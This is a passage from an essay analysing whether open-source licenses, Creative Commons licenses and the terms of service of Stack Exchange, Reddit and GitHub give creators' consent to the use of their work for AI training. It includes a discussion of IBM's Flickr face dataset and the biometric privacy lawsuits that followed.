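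The obvious reply is that nobody has breached a share-alike condition that never took effect. A gardener might give away seeds from a tomato she has bred, on the condition that people who pass on seeds from their own plants do so for free. If a seed company studies the seeds' DNA and develops a patented variety without passing on any seeds from her tomatoes, it has followed the exact wording of her condition. She could also have asked for a share in whatever people learned from the seeds.

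This is a convincing answer to the charge of breach. Copyleft has never obliged everyone who benefits to give something back. A bank can change a GPL program, run it internally and never share its changes, and most programmers who choose the GPL know that. When copyleft does require sharing, the benefit goes to whoever receives the next version rather than to the original developer, so she can't complain that a company gave her nothing in return.

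Even if a company didn't breach a share-alike license by training on a developer's code, that doesn't show she consented. Whether she did depends on why the license's condition never took effect. If the company trained under fair use or an EU copyright exception, it acted without the license. The training may have been lawful, but the company can't then cite the license as her agreement, because its defense was that it didn't need her permission.

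A company that relies on the license has a better claim to consent. It can argue that the GPL let it copy the library privately and that it never distributed anything based on the library. By the license's wording, it had the developer's permission and kept to the terms. But the private use that programmers had in mind, such as a bank's, differs from using private copies to build a product for millions of customers. The novelty of that product supports the developer's objection, although the existence of the AGPL counts against it.

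Unlike the MIT License, the GPL also shows that the author cared what happened to works built from hers. On Dougherty's evidential account of consent, a company has to weigh that evidence even if the copyleft condition never applies. A passage in section 7, written mainly with patents in mind, is further evidence. It says that many people have contributed in reliance on the free software distribution system, that authors decide whether to distribute their software through any other system, and that "a licensee cannot impose that choice". The GPL is therefore fairly good evidence that the 2012 developer would have accepted a model released on free terms, and much weaker evidence that she would have accepted a closed one. The MIT License would give the company no reason to distinguish the two.

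### The copyleft organizations

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, announced in March 2026 that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about FSF founder Richard Stallman. The FSF holds a copyright in the book and publishes it under the GNU Free Documentation License, a copyleft license for texts. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the FSF urging Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. The summary in TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) likewise describes a request for release, not for removal of the book. The FSF was asking for what copyleft authors have traditionally wanted in return for their work, with training data in the role of source code.

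In April 2026 the FSF said that "Responsible AI" licenses, which ban a list of harmful uses, are nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. A clause against AI training would have the same problem, so the FSF doesn't necessarily want authors to be able to forbid training.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, which enforces the GPL for some projects, hosts a guide to the license. The guide describes the GPL family as designed, unlike nearly all other software licenses, to defend users' freedoms, including the freedom to run a program for any purpose. That doesn't settle whether a model trained on GPL code has to be free, and a programmer could cite the guide on either side of the question.

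The Open Source Initiative has gone furthest in defining an open model, and copyleft plays a small part in its definition. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published on its site, requires developers to release the code and weights and to describe the training data. Licenses may, but need not, require modified versions to carry the same terms. The definition's licensing terms don't make a model inherit the license of the code it was trained on. The programmer with the Linux model was protesting the same omission in an earlier draft, which the model satisfied.

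The draft's defenders had a legal reason for not requiring the data itself. Reda explains in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* that the EU's exceptions let developers copy works for training but not republish them. A developer who trained lawfully on a web page with no open license would therefore break the law by handing over the dataset. Reda works for GitHub, which has an interest in the question, but the legal point seems sound and is a serious obstacle to the FSF's demand. If a model was trained on both copyleft and ordinary copyrighted works, nobody may be able to lawfully release the data that copyleft authors want in return. In *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, a talk hosted by the Open Source Initiative, Chandrasekhar says there is "no legal certainty" about how copyleft duties pass from training data to outputs.

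### Extending copyleft to models

Szkalej and Senftleben offer the Creative Commons community two options. It can let copyright exceptions prevail, as they do now, and accept that share-alike will hardly matter for AI. Or it can use the EU's opt-out as leverage. Authors would reserve the right to mine their works, then license AI developers to train on them if the developers release their models on share-alike terms and make their customers accept the same terms. An AI service might require users to agree before it answers a prompt.

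Because the duty would come from contracts, it would apply whether or not the model or its output contained any protected text. They acknowledge that the plan has weaknesses. Research organizations could go on training under the exception that contracts can't override. Commercial developers might turn to other material, and nobody could easily trace an output to a small share-alike source. Someone who received the output from a customer would not have agreed to any contract. They also think the CC BY-SA license would need rewriting, because its current text clearly gives way to exceptions.

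In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose a software license whose copyleft duties extend from training data to the model. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, models trained on the code could count as derivative works, and their developers would have to make key information about architecture and training data freely available. Shanklin and colleagues think this would give programmers more control and discourage companies from calling closed models open. They concede that open models are easier to misuse, and they recommend the license only alongside regulation of how people use AI. As with the GPL, a company that needs no permission to train could ignore the license.

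It is also unclear how useful the return would be. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that someone who receives only the weights, only the code or only the dataset can't reconstruct a model or check how its makers trained it. Even with everything disclosed, retraining may not yield identical weights, partly because the order of random numbers depends on how the computers schedule their work. A programmer can rebuild a program with little more than its source code, but rebuilding a model also takes the training data and computing power.

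None of these proposals can change what people agreed to in 2012. Many authors release code under version 2 of the GPL "or any later version", but section 9 lets the user choose which of those versions to follow. If the FSF published a GPL version 4 with a clause restricting training, a company could keep to version 2. A later version could therefore only give users more permission. Authors who included the "any later version" wording accepted that possibility in advance, trusting the FSF's promise that new versions would be "similar in spirit".

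Authors can also explain how they read the license they already use. In February 2026 dskoll, who wrote the calendar program Remind, added a notice on AI to its license, GPL version 2. *Is it free software?* (rfontana, 2026) quotes the notice from a discussion on the Linux news site LWN. According to the notice, it is unsettled whether a model trained on the code is a derivative work, but if it is, and no fair-use rule applies, people may distribute the model only under GPL version 2. Rfontana had been inclined to think an earlier wording made the program non-free, but found this one acceptable. In the discussion, dskoll (2026) worried about "copyleft washing", in which someone passes copyleft code through a language model and treats very similar output as free of the license. Others in the thread answered that training is a way of studying the code, which free-software licenses must allow.

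Inno3 argues that publishing an interpretation of this kind has practical value even if it isn't binding, because a company takes a greater risk by going against it than by exploiting a license's silence. Remind's notice makes the author's wishes clear to a company in 2026, but any copies that crawlers took before the notice appeared came with only the standard GPL.

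## Creative Commons licenses

Choosing the GPL shows that an author cared what others did with works based on hers. Photographers, writers and musicians who use Creative Commons licenses can express slightly more about their wishes, because they choose among six licenses. All six require credit to the creator, and five add one or two other conditions. Share-alike is much like copyleft, noncommercial (NC) rules out commercial use, and no-derivatives (ND) rules out sharing adapted versions. Creative Commons doesn't recommend its licenses for software, so arguments about them mostly concern text and images.

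Many people choose a license that bars commercial use. Harvey (2022) reports in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that about 464 million photos and videos on the photo-sharing site Flickr carried one of the six licenses in February 2022. About 302 million of them, or 65%, had the noncommercial element.

### What each element asks of a model's developer

In a 2025 primer on AI training, Creative Commons explains that the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. The noncommercial restriction, however, covers every use that needs permission under copyright, including private copying.

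| Element | What it asks | Effect on training, if training needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the creator and indicate changes | None in private; credit is due when someone shares the work |
| Noncommercial (NC) | No use aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment | Rules out commercial training from the first copy |
| No-derivatives (ND) | No sharing of adapted versions | Rules out publishing a model, if the model is an adaptation |
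| CC0 dedication | Nothing | None |

NonCommercial (NC) is the only license element that restricts a company training in private. A company that needs the license can't use an NC photograph to train a commercial model, even if it never shares the photograph or the weights. The license defines noncommercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, the definition includes "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce. The test applies to the use, not the user, so a for-profit company can make a noncommercial use and a university can make a commercial one. Contributors may understand "noncommercial" differently.

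Attribution requirements are easier to meet for a published dataset than for a model. Creative Commons suggests that a developer could link to the source of the training dataset. *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI*, a University of Aberdeen library guide, says it is hard to see how a language model could cite anyone, but adds that a model which copies no particular phrase may not owe credit. Dataset makers have often failed to give credit too. Harvey checked the photos of people in COCO, an image dataset from Microsoft, and found 57,245 under Creative Commons licenses. More than 99% of those required credit, and COCO gave none. COCO listed a web address for each image file, and Creative Commons accepts a link in some cases, but only if the link leads to the credit.

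The effect of ND is less clear. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* holds that it probably prohibits training, because a model is most likely a derivative work. But version 4.0 of the license lets people produce adapted material and forbids only sharing it. Even if a model were an adaptation, a company could train on an ND photograph and keep the weights private, while a lab that published its weights would break the license. As with copyleft, the restriction would affect open developers but not closed ones. The primer advises developers who want to follow ND to leave such works out of training, but it warns that its advice is likely to go further than the law or the licenses require.

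CC0 is a public domain dedication, not a license. In most countries, copyright no longer applies to the work, so developers have no conditions to meet. Someone who chose CC0 gave up even the right to credit, so that choice is better evidence than choosing any of the six Creative Commons licenses that the person was content with any use of the work. Only about 3.8 million of the items in Harvey's Flickr figures carried CC0.

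Some dataset makers respect the restrictions people chose in their licenses. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), eight terabytes of text for training language models, leaves out everything under NC or ND terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a dataset for Dutch language models, starts from the principle that developers should have permission, either in writing or through a permissive license. It treats a model as a possible derivative work and aims to allow commercial models, so it keeps only CC0, CC BY and public-domain text from the Creative Commons material. Both datasets treat CC BY as agreement to training. That is a reasonable reading of the license, but weak evidence that those writers had training in mind.

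### "Now known or hereafter created"

Section 2(a)(4) of version 4.0 seems to have been written for unforeseen technology. It allows people to use the licensed rights "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter created". If a judge read that the way the appeals court read Stravinsky's contract for *Fantasia*, it would easily cover a kind of screen or file that nobody had invented when a photographer chose the license.

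But the clause only covers the media and formats in which people may exercise the licensed rights. It doesn't add to those rights, which are to copy and share the work and, except under ND licenses, to adapt it and share the result. To train an image model, engineers shrink each photograph and turn it into a grid of numbers. The clause plainly permits that conversion, along with any "technical modifications" it requires. Training itself, though, is a new purpose for the photograph rather than a new format, since nobody looks at the converted picture as people watched *Maytime* on television. The clause doesn't cover new purposes.

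A company relying on a Creative Commons license doesn't need it to mention AI training, because the license grants permission for a list of acts and only the NonCommercial (NC) element limits their purposes. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) treats this as a defect because the licenses "do not specify preferences regarding the purpose of data use". Creative Commons treats it as a strength, and its FAQ says that the licenses were "carefully designed to work with all new technologies" and that users need no special permission for a new technology if they meet the conditions. This is much the same argument as the one based on the MIT License's "without restriction", and it has the same weakness, since the licensor may never have thought about purposes.

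The phrase "hereafter created" might still matter to consent. Anyone who read it knew that other people would use the work by means that didn't exist yet, somewhat as a patient in a drug trial knows that some risks are unforeseeable. But it is unclear how many licensors read it. The Creative Commons buttons that people put on their work usually link to a plain-language summary, which links to the license containing the phrase.

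### What Creative Commons thinks a license expresses

Creative Commons has said for years that its licenses apply only where copyright does. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can a CC License Constrain Fair Use* (2025) explains that the licenses can therefore only add to what people may already do.

Creative Commons (2021) applied this principle to the EU's exception for commercial data mining, which is unavailable when a rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine. It concluded that choosing NC or ND does not count as a reservation, for two reasons. First, if the exception covers the mining, the license does not apply, so its terms cannot reserve the right. Second, the licenses exist to permit more than ordinary copyright does, so it would be odd if a photograph under one of them were less open to mining than a photograph with no license.

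The first reason is a bit circular, because the exception covers the mining only if nobody has reserved the right, and that is what is in dispute. A better argument is the license's own interpretation clause, Section 8, under which nobody may read the license as restricting a use that the law would allow without permission. The second reason is sound as an account of what Creative Commons intended, but I doubt that many photographers who picked NC thought they were opening their work to commercial mining.

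A photographer can make a reservation separately, for instance in machine-readable form on a website. The exception then no longer applies, and the license does. In Creative Commons' example, people may mine a CC BY-NC work with such a reservation for noncommercial purposes but not for commercial ones. In the EU, then, the photographer needs both the license and the reservation to prevent commercial mining, which the NC term alone seems to prohibit. By the same reasoning, a reservation does little for someone who chose CC BY, because that license allows commercial use with credit.

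Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) states that copyright law often permits training and that choosing a stricter license to prevent it "is not an effective approach". Its *CC License Guidance* (September 2026) repeats that a stricter license may limit people without stopping AI, and still recommends the most flexible license that meets the creator's goals. It adds that "the only way to guarantee no AI use" is not to share the work.

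The advice may well be correct, but it makes a creator's choice of license worse evidence of their views on AI training. An illustrator who dislikes training but follows the advice will pick CC BY, because a stricter license would hurt teachers and translators without affecting AI companies. A developer would then be wrong to read that license as approval of training.

Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) notes that people often interpret a CC license as permission for AI use, and that this follows from how the licenses work. But it also says the licenses "do not capture the full range of intentions creators have", since some creators are comfortable with AI use, others are not, and many are somewhere in between. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) says AI systems extract value from the commons "without adequate consent", which is hard to reconcile with treating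 a license as sufficient consent.

Creative Commons decided not to rewrite its licenses. The licenses deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and the organization's trademark policy bars people who add restrictions from calling a work CC-licensed, so that anyone who sees the label can rely on the standard terms. Its users also disagree, perhaps irreconcilably, about whether anyone should control uses that copyright doesn't cover. Creative Commons is instead developing CC signals, a separate way to state preferences about AI. Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, wants a firmer protection, a right for authors to refuse training whether or not it is fair use. Creating that right would require a change in the law, because a license can't grant it.

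The notes that introduce the version 4.0 text encourage users to respect a licensor's special requests "where reasonable", though the license doesn't require it. So a photographer who writes "please don't train on this" beside a CC BY label adds nothing enforceable, but a company can't say that such requests have no place in how these licenses work.

### IBM and the Flickr faces

The best-known dispute over training on Creative Commons works was about photos of faces and began before ChatGPT. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of about 100 million photos and videos that people had uploaded to the site since 2004, only some of them under licenses that allowed commercial use. *YFCC100M* (2015) calls it the largest public multimedia collection ever released. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reports that the photos came from 578,268 users.

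In January 2019 IBM released a dataset of about a million of these pictures, with measurements and other annotations of the faces. The company wanted to help researchers make facial recognition fairer, since the datasets in common use had too many white and male faces. *Diversity in Faces* (2019), the paper describing the project, gives the variety of the photos and their Creative Commons licenses as reasons for using the Flickr list.

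NBC News reported on the dataset that March and built a tool that let Flickr users check whether it included their photos. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found about 15 of hers, including a 2013 photo of a school friend's family eating ice cream with two toddlers. West had licensed that photo for reuse, but she told CNN that "if anybody had asked at all, I would have had a different feeling", according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. She takes the narrow reading of an open license in Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), where she objects to people taking a permission given in one context and using it for something entirely different.

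IBM answered that the project was for research and not commercial, that only verified researchers could use the dataset, and that photographers and the people pictured could opt out. Don MacAskill, who ran Flickr by then, thought nobody needed to opt in, because the photographers "had already opted into the Creative Commons license", as quoted by Make Tech Easier. David Shamma, who had helped compile the Flickr list, was less sure, telling CNN that people expect such uses in general but not once they are shown the exact use.

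The day after NBC's story, Creative Commons' *Use and Fair Use* replied that fair use allows people to use all kinds of content freely, and that the licenses address only copyright. It said copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", to settle research ethics or to regulate surveillance. Critics of IBM could take that as a warning that the license didn't make the dataset acceptable. Center for Data Innovation's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) quoted the same remark in arguing that IBM had done nothing wrong. Both readings are fair, because the remark is only about copyright and leaves open whether IBM's use was acceptable on other grounds.

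### The photographer's permission and the subject's consent

At best, MacAskill's defense works only for the photographers. The parents in West's picture hadn't opted into anything, though they had let a friend take the photograph and may have known it was online. Creative Commons' *Should CC-Licensed Content be Used to Train AI?*, from 2021, states that a license to reuse a photo doesn't give permission to use the likenesses of the people in it. Version 4.0 doesn't license the licensor's own privacy and publicity rights either. Licensors agree not to assert them, but only as far as others need to copy, share or adapt the work.

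One of West's pictures in the dataset was a self-portrait, so the photographer and the subject were the same person. Even then, permission to copy the photo is separate from permission to analyze the face. Under version 4.0's wording, West couldn't use a privacy claim to stop someone from reprinting the portrait, but the waiver probably doesn't cover measuring the distance between West's eyes, because reprinting the portrait doesn't require it.

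The opt-out shows how little the project's procedures involved the people pictured. IBM offered no search tool, and NBC's tool searched by Flickr username. The friend's family could find their picture only if they knew that West had taken it, that it was on Flickr and what name West used there. Harvey notes that older face datasets such as FERET and PIE had used consent forms and photography fees before researchers turned to images from the web.

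Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told CNN that companies should get explicit consent from the people whose faces are in the images, and should have to accept that this is sometimes hard. The EFF also argues that rights holders shouldn't control machine learning. These positions are consistent because the first is about a person's face and the second is about a photographer's copyright.

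Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric information. Two Flickr users, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, who had uploaded photos that included themselves, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained its dataset. IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. In 2020 a judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The parties later agreed to end the IBM case. Amazon and Microsoft won in October 2022 because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois, according to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) reports an undisclosed settlement with Google. The cases ended without deciding whether someone who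 licenses a self-portrait has agreed to a face scan.

A photographer's Creative Commons license doesn't cover rights held by others, such as the people in the picture or the owners of characters that appear in it. CommonCanvas is a family of image generators that researchers trained on roughly 70 million Creative Commons images, partly to avoid copyright trouble. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that one of them still produces recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. Presumably some of the photographs included toys, costumes or murals of these characters, which the photographers couldn't license because Disney owns them.

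### A photograph from 2010

Suppose in 2010 a woman photographs her neighbor at a street market and posts the picture on Flickr under CC BY-NC. Her license predates version 4.0, released in November 2013, but defines noncommercial use in much the same way. In 2015 a university lab trains an image-recognition model on her photo and many others, and publishes the weights. In 2022 a company uses those weights to build a paid product.

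Even if the lab needs permission to copy her photo, her license probably grants it. An academic project isn't primarily aimed at commercial advantage, and the lab has to credit her only if it shares the photo itself. *MegaFace* (2015) is a real example of such copying, a set of a million faces from Creative Commons photos on Flickr, released for research. As with the spreadsheet library, whether she consented depends on how broadly one reads her permission. She can hardly have pictured the training, but using a photo in university research is close to what people usually mean by noncommercial reuse.

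If the company downloads the photo and trains on it directly, the copying may be fair use, or it may fall under the EU's exception if she made no separate reservation. In either case the license is irrelevant. Otherwise the company needs permission, and the NC term doesn't grant it. Her license doesn't permit what the company did in any of these cases, so the company can't cite it as her consent. A company that trained on the spreadsheet library could at least cite the phrase "without restriction".

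Her refusal also covers uses she could not have foreseen. She had never heard of image generators, but she ruled out commercial use, which includes use in a paid product. She may only have wanted to keep magazines from printing the picture for free, and might not mind the training. But the company cannot tell that from the label, which is evidence that she would mind.

The company might instead take the lab's weights without touching the photo. It then copies nothing of hers unless the weights have memorized the picture. Creative Commons' cautious advice would still rule this out, because following NC means that no stage, from copying the data to sharing the trained model, can be for commercial gain. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* reads the condition similarly, as allowing open-source chains of development but no commercial links in them. That reading is legally doubtful if the model isn't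 an adaptation of the photo, but it seems right to me as a matter of consent, since the company benefits from a permission that she gave for noncommercial use and would not have had one of its own. Similarly, Harvey cites a New York Times investigation that traced family and wedding photos from MegaFace into commercial, defense and law-enforcement projects.

The lab's intentions in 2015 also matter. If it had planned the product with the company from the start, its copying was arguably aimed at commercial advantage, and the photographer could object to the first step as well as the second. If it had no such plan, it kept to her terms, though it could have released the weights for noncommercial use only.

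Whether the neighbor has grounds to object never depends on whether the photographer does. He agreed to let her take a picture, and neither the NC label nor the lab's academic purpose shows what he would accept. If the lab was teaching a model to recognize fruit stalls, he had little reason to object, in 2015 or later. If it was training face recognition, he had good reason to object in 2015, even though the lab was still complying with the photographer's license.

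## Forum and platform terms of service

The photographer of 2010 chose her license from a list, but people who post on forums and hosting sites usually accept one written by the site's lawyers, as part of the terms of service they agree to when they open an account. Suppose the developer of the spreadsheet library kept it on GitHub in 2012, answered questions about it on Stack Overflow, and complained about date formats on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion boards. She may have done all three in the same week, each under different terms.

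### From the user to the site to the AI company

A company that relies on the MIT License gets permission directly from the developer, but on a platform, permission usually passes through the site. The user licenses a post to the site, which then licenses the post, or sells access to it, to an AI company. The user is not a party to that deal, and unless the terms provide otherwise, nobody has to tell her about it or pay her.

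A site can give others only the permissions its users gave it. If users let it only store and display their posts, it has no permission for AI training to pass on. The word "sublicensable" matters in a site's terms because it lets the site extend its own permissions to others.

A person can consent through someone else. If a woman leaves her keys with a neighbor and tells him to let in whoever he thinks fit, she has consented to the plumber's visit, though she has never met the plumber. But if the neighbor starts charging strangers for tours of the house, she will probably object that she didn't leave the keys for that, even if her words were broad enough to allow it. A platform that sells its users' posts is more like the neighbor selling tours, because it sells them for its own benefit.

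A forum's sale of user posts to an AI company doesn't show that anyone thought permission was necessary. The company may pay for a steady, well-organized feed because scraping is slow and the site may block it. If training is fair use, the company is buying access and doesn't rely on the license users gave the site.

### The clauses of Stack Exchange, Reddit and GitHub

All public posts on Stack Overflow and the rest of the Stack Exchange network carry a Creative Commons share-alike license. Stack Exchange's *What is the license for the content I post?* lists the versions by date: CC BY-SA 2.5 for posts before 8 April 2011, 3.0 from then until 2 May 2018, and 4.0 since. The developer's 2012 answer is therefore under 3.0, and an AI company can rely on that license without dealing with the site.

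Under the terms in force in April 2023, users also gave the company that runs the network a separate, perpetual and irrevocable license to copy, distribute and "commercially exploit" their posts, even those they later removed. The clause limits this to what is "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as maintaining the network and answering legal requests, but the listed purposes are only examples.

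That month, news came out that the company planned to charge AI developers for the posts, and users who read the clause closely disagreed about what it meant. Some read it as two licenses, which would let the company sell posts without following the Creative Commons conditions on credit and sharing. Others read it as one license, with those conditions binding the company too. Before 2018 the company's own license was narrower and allowed copying and adapting posts "in order to provide the Services". It is hard to read those words as covering the sale of a 2012 answer to an AI company.

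Reddit's terms license users' posts to the company, with no public license alongside. More than ten years ago, its user agreement already gave it a "perpetual, irrevocable" license, as quoted in The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content*. The Stack noted that reports of an AI training deal coincided with a revision of the agreement. The license in that version was also transferable and sublicensable.

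Reddit did not mention training in the clause until 16 September 2024. According to its report to California's attorney general, a change effective that day added an example to section 5 of the agreement, saying that the license includes the right to use posts to "train AI and machine learning models". The same section lets Reddit remove metadata from posts, and users waive any claim to attribution. The training sentence was still there in May 2026, according to *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), an entry on a site where volunteers annotate terms of service. *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*, a blog post by Redact, which sells a privacy product, quotes the sentence from the version that took effect on 1 July 2026.

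GitHub's clause has changed most. In an early rewrite of its terms, GitHub said the license was meant to clarify its right to store and serve what users upload. The terms effective 16 November 2020, seven months before the Copilot preview, still let GitHub store, parse and display content and make incidental copies as necessary to provide its service, "including improving the Service over time". GitHub could not sell the content or use it outside the service.

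It is debatable whether those words covered Copilot. GitHub defined its service to include all its products, so a new coding assistant might count as an improvement to the service. But the clause's examples were backups, a search index and showing files to other users, and a reader in 2020 would have taken them to describe ordinary hosting.

The version of GitHub's terms effective 27 April 2026 explicitly allows the company and its affiliates, including its owner Microsoft, to use content to train their AI models. The clause adds that this "does not constitute a sale". It no longer includes the promise not to sell users' content or use it outside the service.

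| | Stack Exchange (April 2023) | Reddit (September 2024) | GitHub (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's own license | Copy, distribute and "commercially exploit" posts | Almost any use, with a right to sublicense | Host, display and analyze content to run and improve the service, and train GitHub's and Microsoft's models |
| Training named in the clause | No | Yes, as an example | Yes |
| Public license beside it | CC BY-SA | None | Whatever the repository's owner adds |
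| After the user removes the content | Continues | Continues | Ends, unless other users have copied the repository on the site |

As the last row shows, a developer who changes her mind can end GitHub's license by deleting her repository, as long as nobody has copied it there with the site's "fork" function. She can't end the other two sites' licenses.

Under GitHub's terms, anyone who adds content to a repository that displays a license agrees to license the addition on the same terms. GitHub describes this as what open-source programmers already expected. The rule resolves some of the doubt about whether every contributor to a project with dozens of them agreed to its license, since each accepted the rule when opening an account. It helps less with bug reports, because GitHub's terms list issues and comments separately from contributions to repositories when describing what other users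 may see.

### Reading and refusing

Reddit's current terms are in one respect better evidence of consent than anything so far in the 2012 developer's case, because they mention AI training, which the MIT License, the GPL and the Creative Commons licenses never do. Somebody who joined Reddit in 2025 agreed to those terms, so there is no need to argue over whether broad, older wording covers a new use. On paper, that person received the disclosure that bioethicists ask for.

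Few people read such terms, however. GitHub's run to nineteen lettered sections, many of which open with a short plain-language summary. The summary above the content license tells users that the rights they give GitHub are "limited to those we need to provide the service". The permission to train Microsoft's models appears three subsections below it, although GitHub doesn't need that permission to host anyone's code. Under Section S, the summaries are not legally binding. A user who relied on them would be mistaken about what she had agreed to, at least on this point.

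Loakman and Lin (2026) complain in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that sites claim their users' consent to AI uses while ordinary users aren't fully aware of what they accepted. In their 2025 survey, they asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favor, while among 76 AI researchers and developers 64% were against and 31% in favor. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact figures mean little beyond the sample. The survey also measured opinions about consent, not whether people read terms. But if close to nine in ten people want explicit consent, they are unlikely to count a sentence in an agreement they haven't read.

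Defenders of the terms can fairly argue that users who click "accept" without reading know they are agreeing to something and have decided that reading isn't worth the trouble, a risk adults may take. This explains why courts often enforce terms that nobody read. It is harder to say what these users have agreed to. The most natural answer is the kind of use the terms were about, which here means showing the post to others, backing it up, and deleting it if it is spam.

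On that view the date of the click matters, as it does with the open licenses. In 2012 nobody considered it ordinary for a forum to sell posts for AI training. By 2026 it may be, and GitHub defends its newest data policy partly by saying that it "aligns with established industry practices". This is uncomfortable for users, because companies can widen what a blind click agrees to if enough of them adopt the same clause. Users who object to the practice then have to read the terms to find out that they allow it.

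Dougherty's evidential account gives users a little more protection. Sites write short versions of their terms because they have good reason to believe that users don't read the full ones, so a click is poor evidence that a user intends to agree to an unusual clause. Posting after seeing a plain notice would be much better evidence, and the notice would be easy for the site to add, though it could put off some users.

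Platform terms are also harder to refuse than open licenses. A programmer who disliked one license could choose another and still publish. A Reddit user who doesn't accept revised terms "must stop accessing and using" the site before they take effect, and GitHub counts continued use after 30 days' notice as agreement to a material change. Leaving is easy for some people, but not for someone whose profession holds its discussions on one site or whose employer keeps its code there. Whether having only poor alternatives makes consent involuntary depends on one's account of voluntariness.

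Leaving Reddit also does not end the license to old posts, because the section of its terms on content survives the end of the agreement. Someone who deletes her account because of the 2024 sentence about training is presumably held to the earlier version, but that license was perpetual and irrevocable as well, so she cannot refuse permission for her old posts after reading the new terms.

### Changes after people had posted

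In May 2018, Stack Exchange's terms began linking to version 4.0 of CC BY-SA, while the footer of each page still named version 3.0. In September 2019, *Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow have moved to CC BY-SA 4.0*, posted by a staff member as user50049, announced that all content would now be available under 4.0, including posts that the site had previously offered under 3.0.

Users objected that the company had changed the license on posts that each author had released under a particular version, and they asked what entitled it to do so. Few had anything against version 4.0 itself. The company gave no real answer for months, and some users raised money for a lawsuit. In March 2020 it gave way and announced that posts from before 2 May 2018 would stay under version 3.0. It still declined to discuss the legal position, and warned that if it ever needed to update the license again, the network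 had grown too large for it to ask every contributor.

The difference between the two versions of the Creative Commons license hardly affects AI training, so the principle matters more than the outcome. By going back to licensing posts by date, the company accepted in practice that a post stays under the license its author agreed to when posting it. The same principle should probably apply to the company's own license, in which case the developer's 2012 answer would be subject to the narrower wording "in order to provide the Services".

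In 2015 Stack Exchange had proposed moving code snippets on its site from CC BY-SA to the MIT License, according to *Stack Exchange*, a page by Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites. After a backlash, the company changed the plan to require attribution and then postponed it indefinitely. Many programmers would call the MIT License more generous, but the users who objected raised legal and practical problems that the company apparently couldn't solve. The episode suggests at least that the site's users noticed and cared about licensing years before ChatGPT.

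Reddit and GitHub avoided this kind of dispute by saying their new terms changed nothing. Reddit's agreement describes training as an "example" of what users had supposedly already licensed. The agreement also states that examples never limit a general term, and it excludes the rule that unclear clauses are interpreted against the party that wrote them, which courts often use to protect people who sign standard contracts. GitHub told its users that the new wording of the content license "clarifies" that it covers AI models.

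Reddit has a better claim than GitHub. Its old license was broad and stated no purpose, so a court could well find that it covered training, as the Second Circuit found that Stravinsky's contract covered video. GitHub's description is hard to accept for Microsoft's models because its 2020 terms expressly denied it any right to use content outside its own service. Permission to train another company's models is therefore new.

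It is less clear whether the new permission reaches old code. The 2026 clause applies to whatever a user has uploaded, regardless of when. If the developer kept using her GitHub account after April 2026, then under GitHub's rules she agreed to the clause, and it covers her 2012 library. If she abandoned the account in 2015, she did not agree through continued use, and GitHub would have to rely on the older terms or on the MIT License in her repository. An abandoned repository may therefore be better protected from the new terms than an active one, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the terms reflected what people want.

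GitHub made a second change at the same time. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), posted on 25 March, announced that from 24 April GitHub would train on the interactions of people using individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless they opted out. This covers what they type, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around the cursor, file names and the comments they write. People on business and enterprise plans are exempt because their employers' contracts govern the data.

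Compared with most of the cases here, GitHub handled this fairly well. It gave thirty days' notice, kept the preference of anyone who had already opted out of an earlier data setting, and let people who refuse go on using every feature. The data is also new, so nobody's old work is affected. The weakness as consent is that GitHub treats silence as agreement. Its announcement refers to people who "decide to participate in this program", but a Copilot user who never saw it participates without deciding anything. A programmer working on a private repository may also not realize that the parts she opens in Copilot can be used for training, even though GitHub doesn't train on the stored files.

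The opt-out also applies only to Copilot interactions and, by the terms' own wording, not to the content license or to code in public repositories. The developer could switch off the training setting in April 2026, believe she had dealt with the matter, and still have GitHub train on her spreadsheet library.

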